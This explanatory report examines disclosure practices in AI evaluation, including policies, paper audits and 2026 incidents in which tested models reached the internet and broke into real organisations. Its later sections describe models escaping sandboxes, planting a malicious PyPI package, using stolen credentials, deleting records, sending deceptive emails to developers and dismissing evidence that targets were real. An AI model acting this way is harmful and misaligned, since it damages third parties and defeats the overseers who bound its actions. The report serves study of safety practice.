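When Transluce finds a security vulnerability, it will generally tell the developer before the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally disclose the vulnerability within 60 days of notifying the developer, but the two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. AISLE allows a month longer for software bugs, although AI flaws are often harder to repair. When Transluce has reason to think that a vulnerability affects other systems, it may also give details to their developers and to the platforms that host them.

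Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. For example, if a chatbot encourages teenagers to skip meals, attackers gain little from knowing this, but parents who know can choose another product. Keeping quiet for 60 days would therefore mainly protect the company.

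The policy has five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good, such as details that help people make chemical or biological weapons. This applies especially to open-weight models.
- It may keep back some of the attack prompts, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples.
- It may skip the early warning if a developer offers no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
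- It may depart from the policy when a confidentiality agreement requires it.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

A developer that wants early warnings therefore has a reason to offer researchers a safe harbour. The exception for confidentiality agreements is more worrying, because it makes the policy least binding for flaws that can be found only with privileged access to a company's systems. An evaluator may have to sign such an agreement to get that access.

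Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. Under this compromise, readers can at least tell when the published evidence is incomplete.

### What AEF-1 requires of evaluators

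Transluce designed its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in such evaluations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it helped set the standard that its policy is meant to meet.

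AEF-1 also has rules on independence, which affect disclosure because an evaluator who depends on a developer may hesitate to publish bad news about it. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. One item on a checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

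In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the AEF-1 checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses people who have just left a company or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also doesn't explicitly prohibit one AI company from controlling the evaluator of a rival, though the evaluator would have to disclose any ownership stake.

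In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's published disclosures, so readers of the assessment could find it too. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably already covers job talks, but a specific question about them would be easy to add and would rely less on evaluators volunteering the information.

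In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. A company's right to remove information limits that control, even if the evaluator is allowed to tell readers about the removal.

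### What security conferences require

Academic researchers also have to follow the ethics rules of the conferences where they publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six computer-security conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, EuroS&P, CCS, NDSS and AsiaCCS. In the table, "conditional" means a conference encourages the item or requires it only in some cases.

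| Item | Conferences |
|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required: USENIX Security, S&P. Conditional: CCS, NDSS |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required: USENIX Security. Conditional: CCS |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required: USENIX Security, EuroS&P, NDSS. Conditional: S&P, CCS |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required: USENIX Security. Conditional: S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Discussion of possible misuse | Conditional: USENIX Security, CCS |
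| Disclosure of ethics-board review | Conditional: USENIX Security, S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities | Conditional: USENIX Security, S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Right to reject papers that don't comply | All six |

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors who offer no way to reduce a harm must list it as an unmitigated risk and explain why they went ahead with the research. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of guidance, but they too can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

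Happe and Cito expect that authors can satisfy most of these rules by describing possible harms without preventing any. Jailbreaks can also go unreported despite the duty to disclose vulnerabilities. Suppose researchers build an AI hacking agent and use a jailbreak to stop the model from refusing. If the agent uses only well-known attacks, the researchers have no new software bug to report, and they may not think of the jailbreak as a finding. Happe and Cito recommend reporting such bypasses to the model's provider early enough for the provider to respond before the method becomes widely known.

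### What MLCommons keeps back

The process for disclosing a software flaw usually ends with publication, but some AI testers never publish the working attack. For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons withholds the exact prompts, the reusable templates and the code. It also withholds parts of its automated judge, including the judge's prompts and decision thresholds. It publishes the scoring rules, the judge's error rates, an overall result for each system, and results for each hazard averaged over all the systems.

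Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible, because nobody can withdraw a published prompt. They also judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than its typical harm. Judging by the worst case is sensible for weapons, but it favours secrecy unless the worst harm that withholding a warning could cause gets equal weight.

Child-safety experts told the team that publishing each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that deal with such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish these results in future, but only with margins of error, which it can't properly provide using its current judge. For weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all systems.

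Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. One of MLCommons' member organisations has reviewed the attacks in this way, but a member is less independent than a reviewer with no connection to the project.

### The case for and against withholding

Withholding a working prompt stops unskilled attackers from copying it. It also protects the test, because developers could train their models on published prompts and raise their scores without making the models safer. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), supports "selective disclosure" for both reasons, along with openness about methods, uncertainty and the exact system tested.

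But secrecy also makes bad tests harder to detect. Because a large jailbreak study had published its requests, Chouldechova's team could show that some of the supposedly harmful ones broke no company policy. If the requests had been secret, other researchers would have had to take the results on trust. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop AI safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement.

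Secrecy can also leave users without a warning. A school choosing a chatbot, for example, can't tell from the MLCommons results which system does worst on self-harm. Secrecy also takes pressure off developers. Stanford HAI quotes Shayne Longpre as saying that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either.

A tester can name the system and publish the kind of failure, how often it happens and when the developer learned of it, without releasing the attack itself. This warns users and gives the developer a reason to act. Researchers who want to repeat the test also need controlled access to the prompts and permission to publish a different conclusion.

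## What researchers and companies disclose

Under the usual rules, a researcher who breaks a model should warn its maker before telling the public, but published papers rarely mention anyone doing so. In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to decide what to disclose about themselves after several of their models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests.

### Eighty papers on language-model security

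In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language models. They searched the main archive of language-technology research for "security" together with terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out the words "attack" and "defense", which might have skewed the sample. Sixty of the papers came from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024.

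The researchers read the parts of each paper where authors usually discuss ethics. If they found no mention of a warning to a vendor, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose" and "contact". They also checked whether the code links led to any code.

| What the paper contained | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 51% |
| Some mention of possible misuse | 37% |
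| A statement that the authors had told a vendor | 0% |
| No usable code | 36% |

The zero looks worse than it is, because in many of the papers the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves and had no vendor to tell. In others, they attacked old open-weight models such as Google's BERT. Lent and colleagues argue that authors should still try to warn the makers of such models, because many people use them. They also found papers on OpenAI's models that didn't report whether anyone had told OpenAI. Excluding the papers with nobody to warn would be fairer, but the share would still be zero.

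Authors also disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Some papers claimed that nobody could misuse the defences they proposed, while another warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it. The warning is more convincing, because attackers have defeated many defences by studying them.

Researchers have practical reasons for not telling vendors about flaws. Language researchers gain credit for testing many models, but they have to contact each company individually, and the company may have no easy way to fix the flaw. Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact those affected 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did.

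They give one good example from outside their sample, a 2024 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and others described how to steal part of a commercial language model. Carlini's group reported the weakness to OpenAI and released the paper only after the company had reduced the risk.

English appeared in 97% of the papers in the sample, and only one paper, on Tibetan, dealt with a language that has very little digital text. Other researchers have used such languages to get past models' safeguards, so an attacker who speaks one may know of weak points that hardly anyone has studied.

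### Fifty-four hacking agents

Happe and Cito audited a narrower and more dangerous kind of research. They reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting an AI agent that breaks into computers with little or no human help. They found 35 of the papers among 215 results from an academic database search. The other 19 came from 186 later papers that cited either of two early works in the field. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only solve hacking puzzles.

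Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentioned misuse and whether it gave defenders any advice, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

They found that 57% of the papers recognised that criminals could use the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against this. They counted three kinds of measure as concrete: reporting a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to those responsible, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers, such as setting traps that waste an AI agent's time.

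The gap of roughly four to one depends on that definition. If general security advice also counts, about a third of the papers reported some measure, and the gap halves. General advice deserves some credit because most of the agents used well-known attacks that ordinary precautions can stop. As an extreme case, Happe and Cito counted every unreleased program as a deliberate precaution and every protected laboratory as a sign that the authors recognised the danger. By that generous standard, authors recognised the danger in 96% of the papers and took precautions in 70%.

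Authors took much more care over their own experiments. 91% of the papers described some protection against accidents, such as running the agent on an isolated computer or having a person approve its commands. A criminal who downloads the agent can remove these protections.

Nine papers, or 17%, described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. Three other papers used models chosen for their weak safeguards. Happe and Cito think bypasses have become routine, and trace the habit to the two early works they started their citation search from, one of them their own.

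Even if 28% of all such papers reported the bypass to the company, a random sample of nine would contain no reports about 5% of the time. The audit is therefore good evidence that reporting isn't standard practice, but it doesn't show whether it happens occasionally or never.

### Is releasing code good or bad?

Half of the 54 papers released something an attacker could use. Of these, 21 released the agent's code, and six more printed its prompts without the full code. Four papers withheld the code or restricted access to it, citing security reasons. The other 23 contained no statement about availability. Some of those authors may have been cautious, and others may not have got round to releasing anything.

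The two audits judge the release of code in opposite ways, so a field that followed one audit's advice could score badly on the other. Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failure, because busy defenders need something they can test at once, while criminals will find the time to rebuild an attack. Happe and Cito count public code as a possible source of harm.

Both positions make sense for the work they describe. Code that fools a text classifier in a laboratory mostly helps people who study that classifier, whereas a hacking agent can be used against any computer on the internet. Lent and colleagues don't want authors to release everything either. They suggest that an author who thinks the code is too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the paper at all.

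Researchers who withheld code weren't more careful in other respects. Those who released code or prompts mentioned misuse more often than the others (70% against 44%). In the papers that released nothing, the only concrete precaution Happe and Cito found was the decision to withhold.

### What the audits can't see

Both audits measure what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A researcher might have emailed OpenAI but left the exchange out of the paper to save space. Happe and Cito therefore call a missing item a gap in reporting and don't mean it as an accusation. Conversely, the statement "we informed the vendor" doesn't show that anyone read the message or fixed the flaw.

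An audit of published papers may miss some of the most careful researchers, those who find a very dangerous attack, tell the company and never publish. Asking authors directly would help, and so would comparing their papers with the reports that companies received.

The choice of papers matters too. Lent and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out preprints such as the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on attacks that transfer between models. They feared that standards might be much worse outside peer review. Happe and Cito included preprints and found no sign of this. Preprints discussed ethics somewhat more often than published papers, though the difference could have been due to chance.

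### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then checked its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

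All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the first incident, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's systems. In the third,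 Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. To protect the victims, the company withheld their names and most of the transcripts, but it promised to release a lightly edited transcript of the PyPI attack and had done so by 9 September.

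Other companies reported similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, again because the site shared a name with the fictional target. The model also found and used credentials for the site. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, Meta said that a configuration error by the testing firm had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and the model breached an outside company.

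Google was the last of the four to disclose a security lapse. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that it had been one of the few AI labs that had not done so. Its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, reportedly without taking any data. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the details after a *Wall Street Journal* story.

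### Who knew, and when

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular said that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

| Company | How it learned of the break-ins | When the public learned | Victims described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found them itself by 24 July | 30 July | Three organisations |
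| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | From Irregular in late July, according to Irregular | First week of August | One company |
| Google | From Irregular in late July, according to Irregular | 18 September | Three companies |

Anthropic says it found the open connection, which neither company had known about, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular's statement could give the impression that it discovered the problem and warned its customers, but the two accounts are compatible if Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic and then passed the warning on.

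On that reading, private disclosure worked quickly. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, and Irregular was warning other developers within about a week of that search. But Anthropic later found a case from January, so some of Irregular's environments had probably been open to the internet for about six months.

Public disclosure was much slower in Google's case, taking seven weeks. That is less than the usual 60 or 90 days, but that time is meant for repairs. Here the repair was to close an internet connection, and Irregular had already said in early August that it had no open issues. Google may have needed time to investigate or to contact the three companies, but it's hard to see how waiting until mid-September to tell the public made anyone safer.

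Martin asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. If Irregular had already told Google in late July, as it later said, it probably knew the answer. Client confidentiality might explain the silence, but it let the company with the most to lose decide what the public could know.

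### Anthropic changes its explanation

An early account can be wrong. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' behavior. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation and had arguably been reasonable to believe it.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now said the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly. The company had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers reran the PyPI attack from various points, with clearer evidence that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

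In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped when it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that episode, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. The September account also said that the model in the first incident had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had mentioned the stolen credentials and database access, but no deletion.

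A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found no other case as serious as the four. This result still depends on Claude recognising such a case in the records of other Claude models.

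Other companies learned from Anthropic's quick report what to look for while they could still check their own tests, so these corrections don't show that Anthropic should have waited until September. But the company could have published the same facts in July while expressing less confidence about why the models acted as they did.

Anthropic also changed the rules for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that these testers should check before every test that the environment has no internet access, and use a monitor that ends any run in which the model leaves the permitted area. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another. And they should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that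 it has no access, because that may turn out to be false.

### One incident or many?

Irregular published its own findings later in August. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the post contained nothing new, gave no dates and used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving the number of incidents. Irregular argued that because the cases all came from a single test scenario, they were not materially separate, however many outsiders they affected.

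Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He was right, because knowing the cause helps prevent a repeat, but a company that fears it was a victim needs to know how many outsiders were affected and when. Irregular's claim about a single scenario also conflicts with Anthropic's July account, in which each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

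Irregular also said it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Its customers are the AI developers, so the statement doesn't cover the companies the models broke into.

The UK's AISI handled a similar problem more openly. In one test, it had deliberately given models internet access, and some of them went beyond the practice network. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. OpenAI says that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and the public learned of them by the next day.

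In its report, AISI named the models, gave the number and nature of the events and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. AISI told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected. Irregular didn't say in its post whether anyone had told the victims, although OpenAI had reported that affected third parties in its case had been notified.

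### Letting outsiders investigate

A company that investigates itself decides which records to search and which results to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, but on different terms.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the separate attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

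OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned repairs. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not of how well OpenAI responded.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks at first, can be extended if both sides agree, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also give METR confidential information, which could help METR learn things the transcripts don't show, such as who was responsible for checking that the test environments were closed.
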